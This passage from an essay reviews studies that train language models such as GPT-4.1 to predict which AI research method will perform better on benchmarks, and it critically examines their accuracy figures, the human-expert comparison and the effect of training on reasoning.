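Experimental results are a more direct target than citations. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of methods that the same paper had tested on the same benchmarks. They removed the results from the descriptions and asked models which method had done better on more benchmarks. The system could also search for related papers published before June 2024. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and tested it on 1,585 pairs that each included at least one method published after that date.

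Training raised two-order accuracy from 51.4% to 77.0%. Wen and colleagues describe untrained models as no better than random guessing, but 51.4% is about twice the score expected from guessing independently in each order.

They also compared the system with human experts on 45 pairs about language models. The system was right on 64.4% of them, and a majority vote among five experts was right on 48.9%. The difference is seven pairs, which could be due to chance. Choosing the best-performing expert for each topic after seeing the results raised the human score to 60.0%.

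The test most similar to choosing an untried idea used 33 pairs from the project with the 43 researchers. Each pair consisted of an unpublished idea and its baseline, and the system was right on 21 of them (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. A rule that always picked the baseline might also do well if most of the new ideas failed.

Wen and colleagues tested for the influence of superficial cues more thoroughly than the citation studies did. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas made little difference. They also had a language model suggest features that might sway the system, such as complexity or specialisation, and checked 289 of them. Accuracy averaged 81.3% when such a feature favoured the winning idea and 68.5% when it favoured the loser. These features evidently influence the system somewhat, but it can often pick the winning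 idea despite them.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar approach, with labels from public leaderboards. Small models trained on past results matched or outperformed frontier models. The study did not test whether such a model would help researchers choose what to work on.

The best result on benchmark outcomes came from training without written reasoning. Wen and colleagues trained one version of GPT-4.1 on labels alone, and it scored 77.0%. They trained others on GPT-4.1's own reasoning, keeping only the reasoning that had led to correct predictions. Those versions scored about 48%, below the untrained model, probably because the filter let through lucky guesses, which had also spoiled some filtered training data in 2024.

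Reinforcement learning handles lucky guesses better, and Scientific Judge shows that a judge can learn to predict citations while writing out its reasoning. But Tong and colleagues don't report results for a judge trained on the same pairs to answer without reasoning. Their results therefore show that training on citations helped, but not whether the reasoning did.
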